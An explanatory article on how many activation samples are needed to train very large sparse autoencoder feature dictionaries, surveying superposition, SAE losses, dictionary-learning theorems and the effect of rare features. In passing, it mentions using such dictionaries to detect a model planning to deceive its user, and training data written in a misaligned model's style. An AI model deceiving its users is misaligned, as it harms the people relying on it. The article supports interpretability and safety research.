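# How much data it takes to learn very large feature dictionaries from model activations

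## What a feature dictionary is and what it is trained on

A feature dictionary is a large set of directions in a neural network's internal activity, each of which should correspond to one concept the network uses. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained AI models, learn these dictionaries from data, mostly with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small second network that rewrites the main model's internal activity as a sum of a few dictionary entries. An SAE dictionary from 2023 might have a few thousand entries. By 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had each trained one with more than ten million, and OpenAI had trained its dictionary on 40 billion samples. It is hard to say whether that was enough, partly because researchers mean several different things by "enough".

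### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a vector of d numbers, called the token's activation at that layer. Among the models listed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), d is 768 in GPT-2, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B. SAE researchers usually work with the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

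Most of the d numbers do not track a single concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) examined the residual-stream dimension most closely tied to apostrophes in a small model. Apostrophes accounted for a large share of its highest values but very little of the rest.

Researchers therefore look for concepts along directions that combine many dimensions at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the assumption behind this, the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is a direction w in activation space, and an activation x is approximately a sum of such directions, each multiplied by the strength z with which its feature is present:

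x ≈ z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₃w₃ + …

Their main argument is that neural networks consist largely of linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can read a linearly stored feature in a single step. Any other format would take more work.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that only some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. For instance, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which needs at least two dimensions. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The design of an SAE assumes that features are directions, so the dictionary will distort or split anything the model stores in another shape.

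A second hypothesis explains why the dictionary should be so much larger than d. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with the dimension. Features stored in nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another, so when one is active, a few others appear faintly active too. This does little harm if most features are absent most of the time, because few of them then interfere at once. Elhage and colleagues named this arrangement superposition and produced it by training a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. When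 each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most k features are active at once, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough to store m features and read each one off with a linear probe (a weighted sum of the d numbers). They also proved that not many fewer would do. The number of dimensions needed doubles when m goes from a million to a trillion, and quadruples when k doubles. The requirement is milder if the active features are random and one only wants to know which they are. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) showed in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that a well-spread set of directions then works with on the order of d / log m active features.

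So millions of features could fit in a layer with a few thousand dimensions, but the claim that they do is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Neurons can respond to unrelated things even when there are no more features than neurons, and dictionary methods find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition. Nobody knows how many features any large language model has, and the researcher picks the dictionary size m.

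### How a sparse autoencoder works

The researcher has the activations but doesn't know the directions or strengths that make them up. Neuroscientists worked on the same problem in the 1990s with patches of natural images. The classical methods search for the best strengths separately for each sample, which is too slow for billions of samples. An SAE instead computes the strengths in one quick calculation, which it learns along with the dictionary.

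The calculation begins with the encoder, which multiplies the activation x by a matrix E with m rows, adds a bias b, and sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU function):

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

The result z is the sparse code, a list of m numbers that should nearly all be zero. Each position in the list is a latent, and a latent is active on a token when its number is above zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code:

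x̂ = Dz + c

Here c is another bias, and each of the m columns of D is the direction belonging to one latent. Those columns are the dictionary. Training adjusts E, D and the biases to make the following loss small, on average over all the activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researcher sets. Ideally, the penalty would be on the number of active latents, whose average per token is called L0. But a small change in a latent's strength does not change this count, so the count provides no useful gradient for training, and researchers penalise the sum of the strengths instead (the L1 penalty). The SAE could lower this penalty without changing anything else by halving every strength and doubling the length of every column of D. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length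 of each column at one, or by multiplying each strength in the penalty by its column's length.

A small example uses three directions that Ivanitskiy and colleagues picture as colours in a plane: red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), each 120 degrees from the other two. Suppose that only green is present on some token, with strength 2. The activation is then 2 × (−1/2, √3/2), or about (−1, 1.73). Suppose also that the SAE already has these three directions as its dictionary, uses them as the rows of E, and has no biases. Multiplying the activation by each row gives −1 for red, 2 for green and −1 for blue. The negative numbers are pure interference, and ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the code (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns twice the green direction, which is the original activation. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

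The penalty is needed because the three directions add up to zero, so the codes (1, 3, 1) and (0, 2, 0) rebuild exactly the same activation and have the same reconstruction error. The penalty is 0.5 for the first code and only 0.2 for the second, which is the correct one. Training with this loss also pushes strengths below their true values, a bias known as shrinkage. For example, the code (0, 1.95, 0) has a reconstruction error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.195, and the total of 0.1975 is slightly lower than the correct code's 0.2. Interference is harder to remove when two features are active together. When red and green both have strength 1, the same encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right latents at half their strength.

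*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) dropped the penalty. Its TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries of the code, sets the others to zero, and trains on reconstruction error alone. This lets the researcher set L0 directly instead of by trial and error with λ, and it removes the pressure towards shrinkage. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, even if it needs fewer. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) loosened the rule by keeping the n × k largest entries across a batch of n tokens, so that k becomes an average. In its experiments, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold selects the entries, because otherwise a token's code would depend on the other tokens in its batch.

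The choice of k (or λ) affects both the quality of reconstruction and the features learned. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE trained at the wrong L0 learns incorrect features. If so, more data at the same setting may not correct them.

None of these losses refers to concepts, so researchers find out what a latent responds to after training, by collecting the passages on which it is most active. Cunningham and colleagues found one that fired almost only on apostrophes. Removing its contribution from the residual stream mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s".

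### What counts as one sample

An SAE needs no labelled data. Researchers freeze the weights of a trained language model, run text through it and save the activation of every token at one chosen layer. Each token's activation is one training sample, so a million passages of 128 tokens yield 128 million samples. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) formally defines the training set as the multiset of these vectors, meaning that duplicates count separately. The same word gives a different activation in a different sentence because earlier layers have mixed in information from the tokens before it. Samples from one passage also resemble each other more than samples from separate documents do, so these 128 million samples contain less variety than 128 million independent ones would.

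Researchers usually filter the training set lightly. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, excludes the marker that opens each sequence and any activation more than ten times the reference size.

The number of samples in the set can differ from the number the SAE sees in training. Cunningham and colleagues went through their data one to three times, while Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic used each activation once in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). It is often unclear which of the two numbers a report of "training tokens" refers to. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) treats unique activations and total presentations as separate variables. The distinction also matters for storage, since 500 million activations of dimension 4,096 fill about four terabytes at two bytes per number.

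The training text is mostly general web text and similar collections. Cunningham and colleagues used the Pile, and Bussmann and colleagues used OpenWebText. Some researchers now mix in other material, as in *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), whose SAEs were trained on roughly 64% Pile text, 35% chat logs and 1% examples written in the style of a misaligned model. Templeton and colleagues used text resembling part of their model's original training data, with no images and no dialogues in Claude's assistant format, but some of their latents still responded to relevant images. Passage length also matters, because a concept that takes a page to develop cannot appear in a short excerpt. Gao and colleagues cut their text into 64-token pieces and acknowledged that this might be too short to capture GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

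### From thousands of latents to millions

In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries on 5 to 50 million activations from models with d = 512 and d = 1,024. The dictionaries had between d/2 and 8d latents, and each run took less than an hour on one GPU. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and many of the 34 million never fired in a large test sample. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens, at least 800 times the data used in the 2023 runs.

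Much current research runs at a smaller scale. The recipe in *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) is typical for that year, with 65,536 latents, 500 million tokens and an average of 80 active latents per token. That comes to about 7,600 tokens per latent, compared with roughly 2,500 in the GPT-4 run. Since each token activates about 80 latents, the average latent fires some 600,000 times during training, but a latent for something rare may fire far less often.

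### Four meanings of "enough data"

Reconstruction is the easiest goal to measure. The measure is explained variance, the share of the variation in held-out activations that the SAE reproduces. It was at least 65% for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. By this measure, there is enough data once training on more activations no longer raises explained variance. However, high explained variance does not guarantee a useful dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that in the extreme case of unlimited latents and k = 1, an SAE could place a latent at every point of the space and reconstruct everything perfectly while revealing no structure.

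Theorists usually apply a stricter standard, which is that the learned dictionary must recover the right directions. They assume that the activations come from a true dictionary and ask how many samples it takes for the learned one to match it, up to reordering and rescaling. This requires identifiability, meaning that only one dictionary fits the data. The classical results guarantee identifiability by requiring directions that are close to perpendicular, and Barez and colleagues doubt that the features of a large language model meet this condition. Nobody has the true dictionary for such a model either, so the learned one can't be compared against it.

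Without that list, one can still train a second SAE on the same data from a different random start and check whether the same latents reappear. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half do, and that frequent, clear-cut latents reappear more reliably than rare ones. More data does not necessarily improve reproducibility at the same rate as reconstruction. The main finding of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* is that an SAE can do well on functional tests without its features being reproducible.

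A safety researcher may not care about these averages and only want to know whether the dictionary has a latent for one rare concept, such as a model planning to deceive its user. The number of examples of that concept then becomes the obstacle. A concept present on one token in ten million turns up about five times in 50 million activations, and about 4,000 times in 40 billion. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that even their largest dictionary was orders of magnitude too small to capture all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

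## What dictionary learning theory guarantees about sample size

Most theorems about recovering a true dictionary come from signal processing and predate the use of SAEs on language models. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, they give sample sizes from under 100,000 to tens of trillions. Some of these are sizes that suffice, while others are minimums below which every method fails. The theorems also measure success in different ways.

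### Sample complexity and identifiability

The standard model arranges n activations as the columns of a matrix Y:

Y = DX + noise

The m columns of D are the true features, or atoms, each of unit length. Each column of X contains the feature strengths for one sample (the code z of an SAE), at most k of them nonzero. The learning method is given only Y. Its sample complexity is the smallest number of samples n at which it returns a dictionary within a stated error of D, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every D in some permitted class.

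Theorists measure the error in two ways, after matching the order and signs of the estimated atoms to those of the true atoms. The worst-atom error is the largest distance between a true atom and its estimate. The total error is the sum of the squared distances over all m atoms. If each of a million estimates is a distance of 0.1 from its true atom (a cosine similarity of 0.995), the worst-atom error is 0.1 but the total error is 10,000.

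Sample complexity is finite only if the dictionary D is identifiable. D is identifiable if every dictionary D′ that reproduces the noiseless data, so that DX = D′X′, with codes X′ just as sparse as X, is D with its columns reordered and rescaled.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can fail. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a TopK SAE with k = 2 has instead learned the directions of (2, −1) and (−1, 2), each about 27 degrees off. Any activation (a, b) equals (2a + b)/3 times the first vector plus (a + 2b)/3 times the second. For example, (3, 1) has weights 7/3 and 5/3. Both weights are positive whenever a and b are, so the SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly with the wrong dictionary.

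An L1 penalty would favour the true pair here, because the wrong pair needs larger strengths. But if the two features always appear together at equal strength, a wrong dictionary has a lower L1 loss than the right one. A single merged latent along the diagonal rebuilds (1, 1) with a strength of 1.41, while the correct code has a total strength of 2. More samples of the same kind cannot change that.

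### Counting equations and unknowns

In the TopK example, each new activation supplies two numbers but also brings two unknown strengths, which leaves nothing over to settle the dictionary. The same count works in general. The n samples supply nd numbers, and the unknowns are the md entries of the dictionary and the nk nonzero strengths. For the numbers to cover the unknowns, nd must be at least md + nk, so

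n ≥ md / (d − k)

With m = 1,000,000, d = 4,096 and k = 80, this comes to about 1.02 million samples, or slightly more than one per atom. When k is as large as d, no number of samples is enough.

The count is only a heuristic, since it ignores noise and the problem of working out which strengths are nonzero. However, Sakata and Kabashima (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning*, obtained the same formula for the best possible learner, assuming random dictionaries, noiseless data, and m, d, k and n all growing in proportion. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that gives precise answers without a full proof. An older guarantee that they quote required (k + 1) times as many samples as there are ways to choose k atoms out of m, which for the dictionary above is about 10³⁶³.

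A fast algorithm may need more samples than the minimum that determines the dictionary. In one case that Sakata and Kabashima worked out, where d is half of m and a fifth of the strengths are nonzero, about 1.7 times m samples are enough to determine the dictionary, but the wrong solutions that could trap a fast algorithm disappear only above 3.8 times m.

### Convergence of the loss

If the goal is only good reconstruction, the question is how far the average loss on the training samples can differ from the average loss on new ones. Seibert, Kleinsteuber and colleagues (2014), in *On the Sample Complexity of Sparse Dictionary Learning*, bounded this gap for all dictionaries at once. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t), it is at most

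2√(β log n / n) + √((β + t/√8) / n)

where β is md/8 times a modest constant. The bound has to hold for all dictionaries because the learner chooses one after seeing the data. The proof covers the space of dictionaries with a fine grid, bounds the gap at each grid point, and adds up the chances of failure. The number of grid points grows exponentially with md, which is how md enters the bound.

This theorem assumes only that the activations have bounded length, and no true dictionary has to exist. Because these assumptions are so weak, the bound is very loose. For m = 1,000,000 and d = 4,096, β is about 1.1 billion. The loss of the best dictionary lies between 0 and 0.5 in the theorem's units, so the bound is uninformative until it falls below 0.5, which takes about 570 billion samples. Getting it down to 0.05 takes about 66 trillion. These figures are for the worst case over every possible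 distribution of data, and SAEs trained on far fewer activations do reconstruct held-out ones. The theorem also assumes the best possible code for each activation, which an SAE's one-step encoder may not find.

A small gap does not imply a correct dictionary either, because the wrong pair in the TopK example has zero reconstruction error on both old and new samples.

### Numbers of samples that suffice for recovery

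To guarantee the right directions, theorists need stronger assumptions and usually a specific algorithm. The one that Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, analysed starts by comparing pairs of samples. Two activations with no atom in common have an inner product near zero, because the atoms are nearly perpendicular, so a large inner product is a sign of a shared atom. The algorithm links such pairs, finds the overlapping groups of samples that share one atom, and estimates that atom from the direction in which its group varies most. It then refines all the estimates by repeated averaging. The number of samples required is of the order of

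(m²/k²) log m + mk² log m + m log m log(1/ε)

where ε is the worst-atom error. Noise of standard deviation σ multiplies this by σ²/ε². Only the first term, which comes from finding the groups, is quadratic in m.

Another method starts from an approximate dictionary, then alternates between solving for the codes with the dictionary fixed and refitting the dictionary with the codes fixed. *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (Agarwal, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2014) proved that on noiseless data, given on the order of m² log m samples, the bound on the error at least halves in each round. The proof reuses the same samples in every round, whereas the analysis by Arora and colleagues needs fresh ones. So under these assumptions, once there are enough unique activations, repeating them is sufficient to reach any accuracy.

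The assumptions are severe. Agarwal and colleagues require k, the number of active atoms per sample, to be below a constant times d^(1/6), and d^(1/6) is only 4 when d is 4,096. With the constants they give elsewhere in the theorem, d would have to exceed 2.5 billion to allow even one active atom per sample. The starting dictionary must also be within 1/(2592k²) of the true one. The proof shows why the alternating method can work, but it does not cover any existing language model.

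A linear rate is possible from a good enough start. Schnass (2015), in *Convergence radius and sample complexity of ITKM algorithms for dictionary learning*, studied a simple procedure in which every sample selects the k atoms it matches best and every atom becomes the average of the samples that selected it, with signs corrected. The samples needed for a worst-atom error of ε are of the order of

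m log m / ε²

The error falls as one over the square root of the number of samples, as it usually does for an average. For m = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1.4 billion samples, up to an unknown constant. The initial error can be as large as about 1/√(log m), which is much looser than the alternating method requires. For a fixed target error, k can be on the order of d / log m, or about 300 here before unknown constants, so the 80 active latents of a typical SAE are not obviously out of range.

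### Numbers of samples below which every method fails

The number of samples proven sufficient may be larger than necessary because the algorithm is wasteful or the proof is loose. In *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning*, Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2015) looked for limits that apply to every method, however much computation it uses. They treated learning as communication, in which the samples transmit a choice of one dictionary from a finite list. The dictionaries on the list are well separated, so an accurate learner could tell which one was chosen. They then bounded the information that n noisy samples carry about the choice. If that is too little to tell the dictionaries apart, Fano's inequality from information theory implies that any learner must often choose wrongly, so its error must be large.

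For sparse codes, their lower bound on the error of the best method in the worst case is

(1/320) × min{ r², (2m / (SNR · n · d)) × (m(d − 1)/10 − 1) }

Here r is the radius of a known neighbourhood that contains the true dictionary, and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, the average squared length of the signal divided by that of the noise. When n and d are large, the bound is close to m² / (1600 · SNR · n). The bound approaches zero only if n grows faster than m², and Jung and colleagues conclude that the sample size has to scale with m².

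Their error is the total error, however, summed over all m atoms. Dividing by m gives a bound on the average squared error per atom:

m / (1600 · SNR · n)

To hold this constant as the dictionary grows, n only has to grow in proportion to m. Going from one million latents to 16 million takes 16 times the data under the linear rule and 256 times under the quadratic one.

For an average squared error of 0.01 per atom at an SNR of 1, the bound requires 62,500 samples. That is fewer than the counting argument gives, and too few to show every atom even once, which Jung and colleagues note takes on the order of (m/k) log m samples, or about 170,000 here. A total error of 0.01 requires 62.5 billion samples, because the typical atom can then be off by only 0.0001. If we treat everything an SAE misses as noise, an SAE that explains 65% of the variance has an SNR of about 1.9, so assuming an SNR of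 1 does not distort the comparison much.

*DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) scaled an older dictionary learning algorithm to millions of activations and matched the performance of SAEs. The paper cites the bound above as showing that additional dictionary elements require "a quadratic number of additional samples". This is correct for a fixed total error but not for a fixed error per atom, which is closer to what an interpretability researcher wants.

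Valentin and colleagues also state the bound for Gaussian strengths and define the SNR as the variance of one nonzero strength divided by the variance of the noise in one dimension. The original bound doesn't require Gaussian strengths, and its SNR compares whole vectors. Both details match *Performance Limits of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (2014), an earlier conference paper by the same authors as the original bound. With k = 80 and d = 4,096, the two SNRs differ by a factor of about 51. The conference paper's theorem doesn't apply to this case, because for a million atoms it requires more than 7,000 dimensions even when k is 1.

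A lower bound alone cannot show that a linear number of samples is enough. Jung and colleagues show that it is enough in one case, using a simple thresholding method whose total error is at most about 4(m²/n)(1/SNR + 1), or on the order of m/n per atom. But their result assumes that the true dictionary has as many atoms as dimensions and is close to a known dictionary. Schnass's theorem covers dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions, but it also requires a good initial estimate.

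The table compares the results for m = 1,000,000 and d = 4,096. It uses a value of one for any constant that a theorem leaves unspecified, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful in those cases.

| Result | Target and conditions | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues | Necessary for a squared error of 0.01 per atom, SNR 1 | 62,500 |
| Counting argument | Necessary for exact recovery without noise, k = 80 | 1.02 million |
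| Schnass | Sufficient for a worst-atom error of 0.1, good start | 1.4 billion |
| Jung and colleagues | Necessary for a total squared error of 0.01, SNR 1 | 62.5 billion |
| Arora and colleagues | Sufficient without noise, k = 7 | 280 billion |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Sufficient without noise, good start | 14 trillion |
| Seibert and colleagues | Sufficient for a loss gap of 0.05, any data | 66 trillion |

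The best-supported estimate is that keeping the error per atom constant requires a number of samples proportional to the number of atoms, m, perhaps with an extra factor of log m. The constant could be anywhere from about one sample per atom to thousands. None of these theorems shows that a linear number of samples is enough when training starts from random or roughly initialised directions, as it does for SAEs.

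### Assumptions that model activations break

All the recovery theorems above assume that the atoms are about equally common. Schnass shuffles the atoms at random for every sample, and Agarwal and colleagues choose each active set uniformly. With a million atoms and k = 80, each atom is active on one token in 12,500, so 1.4 billion samples contain about 110,000 examples of it. A feature active on one token in ten million would have only 140 examples. When frequencies are unequal, the number of samples needed depends on the rarest feature of interest rather than on m.

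The assumption that features are active independently also fails. Arora and colleagues allow some dependence, but the chance that three atoms are active together must stay within a constant factor of what independence would give. Features of language come in clusters. For example, a feature for a French verb ending will rarely be active without one for French text. When two features are always active together, a dictionary can merge them into one latent, as in the earlier example. The theorems also assume that samples are drawn independently, but tokens from the same passage are not, so the effective n is smaller than the token count.

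The third assumption is low coherence, where coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms. A classical condition that Valentin and colleagues cite guarantees that simple algorithms find the right code if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

The Welch bound, a limit on how far apart a given number of directions can be, implies that a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.0156. Even for the best possible dictionary of this size, the guarantee therefore holds only up to k = 32 active atoms. A million random directions would include a pair with a cosine of about 0.11, which lowers the limit to about 5. Many SAEs exceed both limits, with 80 or more active latents.

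Recovery may still be possible, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and a single close pair of atoms is enough to violate it. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) uses a more lenient condition based on the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of linearly dependent columns. If the spark exceeds 2k, every noiseless activation has only one k-sparse code. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a spark of 4,097, which would allow k up to 2,048. However, even when the noiseless code is unique, a small error in the activation can cause a large error in the code.

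*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that an SAE trained on a model's reasoning meets both a coherence condition and a limit of the form k < c/μ. This is weak support because the true dictionary is unknown, so the check used the learned one, which can have well-separated features without matching the true one. The theorem also doesn't specify the constant c.

Finally, activations are not exactly sparse sums of fixed directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a feature the model stores as a curve does not fit this form. Whatever the dictionary misses goes into the noise term, which Jung and colleagues assume is Gaussian and independent of the signal. But in a real model, this includes features that the dictionary is too small to hold, and they depend on the context just as the captured features do. The classical models also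 assume that strengths are equally likely to be positive or negative, while the latents of a standard SAE are never negative.

### Theorems about SAEs themselves

An SAE has to learn an encoder as well as a dictionary, so *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) defines success as the SAE's code equaling the true feature strengths, which is a stricter target than finding the right directions.

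*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines near-identifiability without reference to a true dictionary. An SAE is nearly identifiable if two independent training runs on infinite data are guaranteed to give almost the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. This is a minimum requirement, because two runs that disagree cannot both be right.

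A stable dictionary does not guarantee that two runs activate the same latents. For some dictionaries, any accurate encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different latents on some inputs. A theorem gives three conditions under which two runs must agree. First, both must reconstruct nearly every activation well. Second, the latents that are active on any two activations, taken together, must point in nearly perpendicular directions. Third, the combinations of active latents and their strengths must be varied enough, which rules out two latents that always occur together. The classical version of the second condition is infeasible to check because it covers every possible combination of latents. This version covers only combinations that occur in the data, so it can be estimated from a trained SAE. Under these conditions, the disagreement between runs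 shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The theorem assumes infinite data, so it gives no sample size.

In an experiment by Nelson and colleagues on artificial data, the design of the SAEs, rather than the amount of data, limited how well two of them agreed. They generated noiseless activations in 768 dimensions from 4,096 random atoms, with 40 active at a time. Each SAE trained on about 82 million samples without repeats, or 20,000 per atom, although by the counting argument the requirement is about 4,300 samples in total. Two ordinary TopK SAEs still agreed poorly, with an average cosine of 0.61 between matched latents, partly because half of the artificial strengths were negative, which TopK latents cannot express. A variant that allows negative strengths reached 0.94. Adding a penalty on overlapping directions and an encoder that refines its code in five steps raised this to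 0.999, though the same combination did not improve agreement on activations from a real language model.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that true features exist and that their strengths are never negative. Its first theorem gives conditions under which these features are identifiable, even if their number is unknown. Any larger dictionary that also explains the data must then consist of separate groups of atoms, each of which combines into one true feature. The theorem requires at least as many samples as features, in line with the counting argument. The number of features active at once must also stay bounded as the dictionary grows, and no feature may appear in more than a small fraction of the samples that contain another. That fraction must be far below 1/√m, where m is the number of features. For a million features, 1/√m is 0.1%, a limit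 that ordinary language would constantly exceed. In simulations with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√m.

They believe their second theorem is the first proof that an SAE training algorithm recovers all the true features. The algorithm uses each latent's bias to control how often it fires. For each feature, a very wide SAE will by chance start with at least one latent that aligns with that feature and only weakly with the others. Each gradient step strengthens this alignment, because the samples that activate the latent contain its feature more often than any other. After a constant number of steps, the latent points almost exactly along the feature. This requires latents to fire more often than the features they are to learn, but not too much more often.

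The proof treats latents as if they learned independently, so several can learn the same feature, and the required width is very large. For 384 features, with three active at a time and latents that fire on 1% of samples, the formula gives about 400 million latents. In simulations of ordinary training, where latents interact, about three per feature were enough. Once one latent has learned a feature, it removes that feature from the reconstruction error, so learning it again would not reduce the error further.

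The training theorem requires each feature's frequency to be within a polylogarithmic factor (a power of log m) of the most common feature's, but it gives no simple formula for a sufficient n. Chen and colleagues tested this frequency condition in a simulation by making half of the features rarer than the rest. The algorithm recovered significantly fewer of the rare features once they occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common ones. A version with several groups of latents, each tuned to a different firing rate, still found a good share of the rare features when they occurred less than a tenth as often.

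## How rarity raises the number of samples needed

A feature's frequency p is the share of tokens on which it is active. To learn a feature, an SAE needs training data in which the feature occurs often enough to estimate its direction. Giving the feature a latent must also lower the loss enough for the optimiser to do it. More text makes a feature more likely to occur and its direction easier to estimate, but the optimiser may still use the latent for something else.

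### The chance that a feature never occurs

A feature of frequency p is absent from any one token with probability 1 − p. If tokens are independent, the chance that it is absent from all n of them is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The approximation works because log(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The product pn is the expected number of occurrences.

Suppose p is one in a billion, which may be realistic for some concepts that matter for safety. A billion tokens contain one occurrence on average, and the chance that they contain none is e^(−1), or about 37%. In 40 billion tokens, the number OpenAI used to train a dictionary on GPT-4 activations, the average is 40 occurrences, with a standard deviation of about 6, and the chance of none is negligible.

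A 99% chance of seeing the feature at least once requires pn = 4.6, which is 4.6 billion tokens in this example. If a million features all had this frequency, a 99% chance of seeing every one would take about 18 billion tokens, because the chances of missing each one add up. The general rule for m features is roughly n = (log m)/p. When all m atoms are equally common, p is k/m and the rule becomes (m/k) log m, which Jung and colleagues give as the number of samples needed to see every atom at least once.

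Only unique activations count towards n here, because a second pass over the same data cannot supply a feature that they lack.

### Estimating a direction from its occurrences

Suppose that a feature with direction w and strength z occurs on N = pn tokens, and that we somehow know which ones. After subtracting the average activation of all tokens, each of these activations is

x = zw + r

where r is everything else in the activation, mainly the other active features. The simplest estimate of w is the average of the N activations divided by z. The part zw is the same every time, while the r terms point in different directions and partly cancel. If they are independent with mean zero and an average squared length of v, the typical error of the estimate is

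ε ≈ √(v / (z²N)) = √(v / (z²pn))

The error falls as one over the square root of the number of occurrences, N, and rises with the amount of interference, v. When k − 1 other features are active, all with strength z and nearly perpendicular, v is about (k − 1)z² and the error is about √((k − 1)/N).

With k = 80 and the 40 occurrences from the last example, ε is 1.4, so the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true direction is only about 0.58. That is a poor estimate, though far better than a random guess, which would score about 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 7,900 occurrences, or 7.9 trillion tokens for a feature active on one token in a billion. That is about 1,700 times as many tokens as it takes to be 99% sure of seeing the feature once.

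When all atoms are equally common, p = k/m, and the formula requires about m/ε² samples. This agrees with Schnass's theoretical requirement of m log m / ε² except for the logarithm.

An SAE that has already learned the other features can do better than plain averaging by subtracting them first. If it explains 65% of the variance, only 35% of the interference remains, and the number of occurrences needed falls from 7,900 to about 2,800. But neither subtraction nor averaging removes a feature that often occurs with w if the SAE hasn't learned that feature separately. For instance, if another feature of equal strength is present on half of the tokens that contain w, and is otherwise rare, the average includes half of that feature's direction however large N becomes. This may explain why recovery dropped so sharply with co-occurrence in the simulations by Chen and colleagues.

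The calculation also assumed that we know which tokens contain the feature. An SAE has to infer this from the activations, and false alarms become a serious problem when the feature is rare. Suppose the latent already points exactly along w. With k = 80 and d = 4,096, the other active features add random interference to its reading, with a standard deviation of about 0.14z. If the interference is roughly Gaussian, a threshold at half of z wrongly lets through about one token in 6,000. For a feature that occurs on one token in a billion, that means 170,000 false alarms for each real occurrence. Even with the threshold at 0.84z, false alarms would be about as common as correct detections, and the latent would miss an eighth of the real cases. Because the latent is trained on this mixture of real and false cases, its direction can drift towards whatever causes the false alarms.

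### Occurrences in the same document

All of these numbers assume independent tokens, but rare features tend to be concentrated in a few documents. A feature for an obscure chemical may be active 20 times in one article and nowhere else in a million pages. If a feature occurs b times on average in each document that contains it, the expected number of such documents is pn/b, and the chance of complete absence is closer to

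e^(−pn/b)

With b = 20, the 40 expected occurrences in 40 billion tokens come from only two documents on average. The chance that the chemical and its feature are both absent from the data is then 14%, instead of practically zero. With a billion tokens, that chance is 95% instead of 37%.

The occurrences that do appear are also worth less. In a French legal contract, features for French and for legal language are active on nearly every token, so averaging 20 tokens from the contract hardly reduces their interference. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in clusters like this. If the interference on two tokens from the same document has correlation c, then N occurrences are worth about

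N / (1 + (b − 1)c)

independent ones. With c = 0.3, which is only an illustrative value, the 40 occurrences are worth about 6.

*Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports* (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, 2018) gives a theoretical reason why variety of context matters. A dictionary cannot be recovered if one of its atoms appears in very few samples. If the atoms are well separated and their strengths are equally likely to be plus or minus one, a number of samples polynomial in the dictionary's size is enough to determine it, provided that every three atoms appear together in at least a small share of the samples. The same condition on pairs is not enough, since the paper constructs a case in which every pair appears together but more than one dictionary fits.

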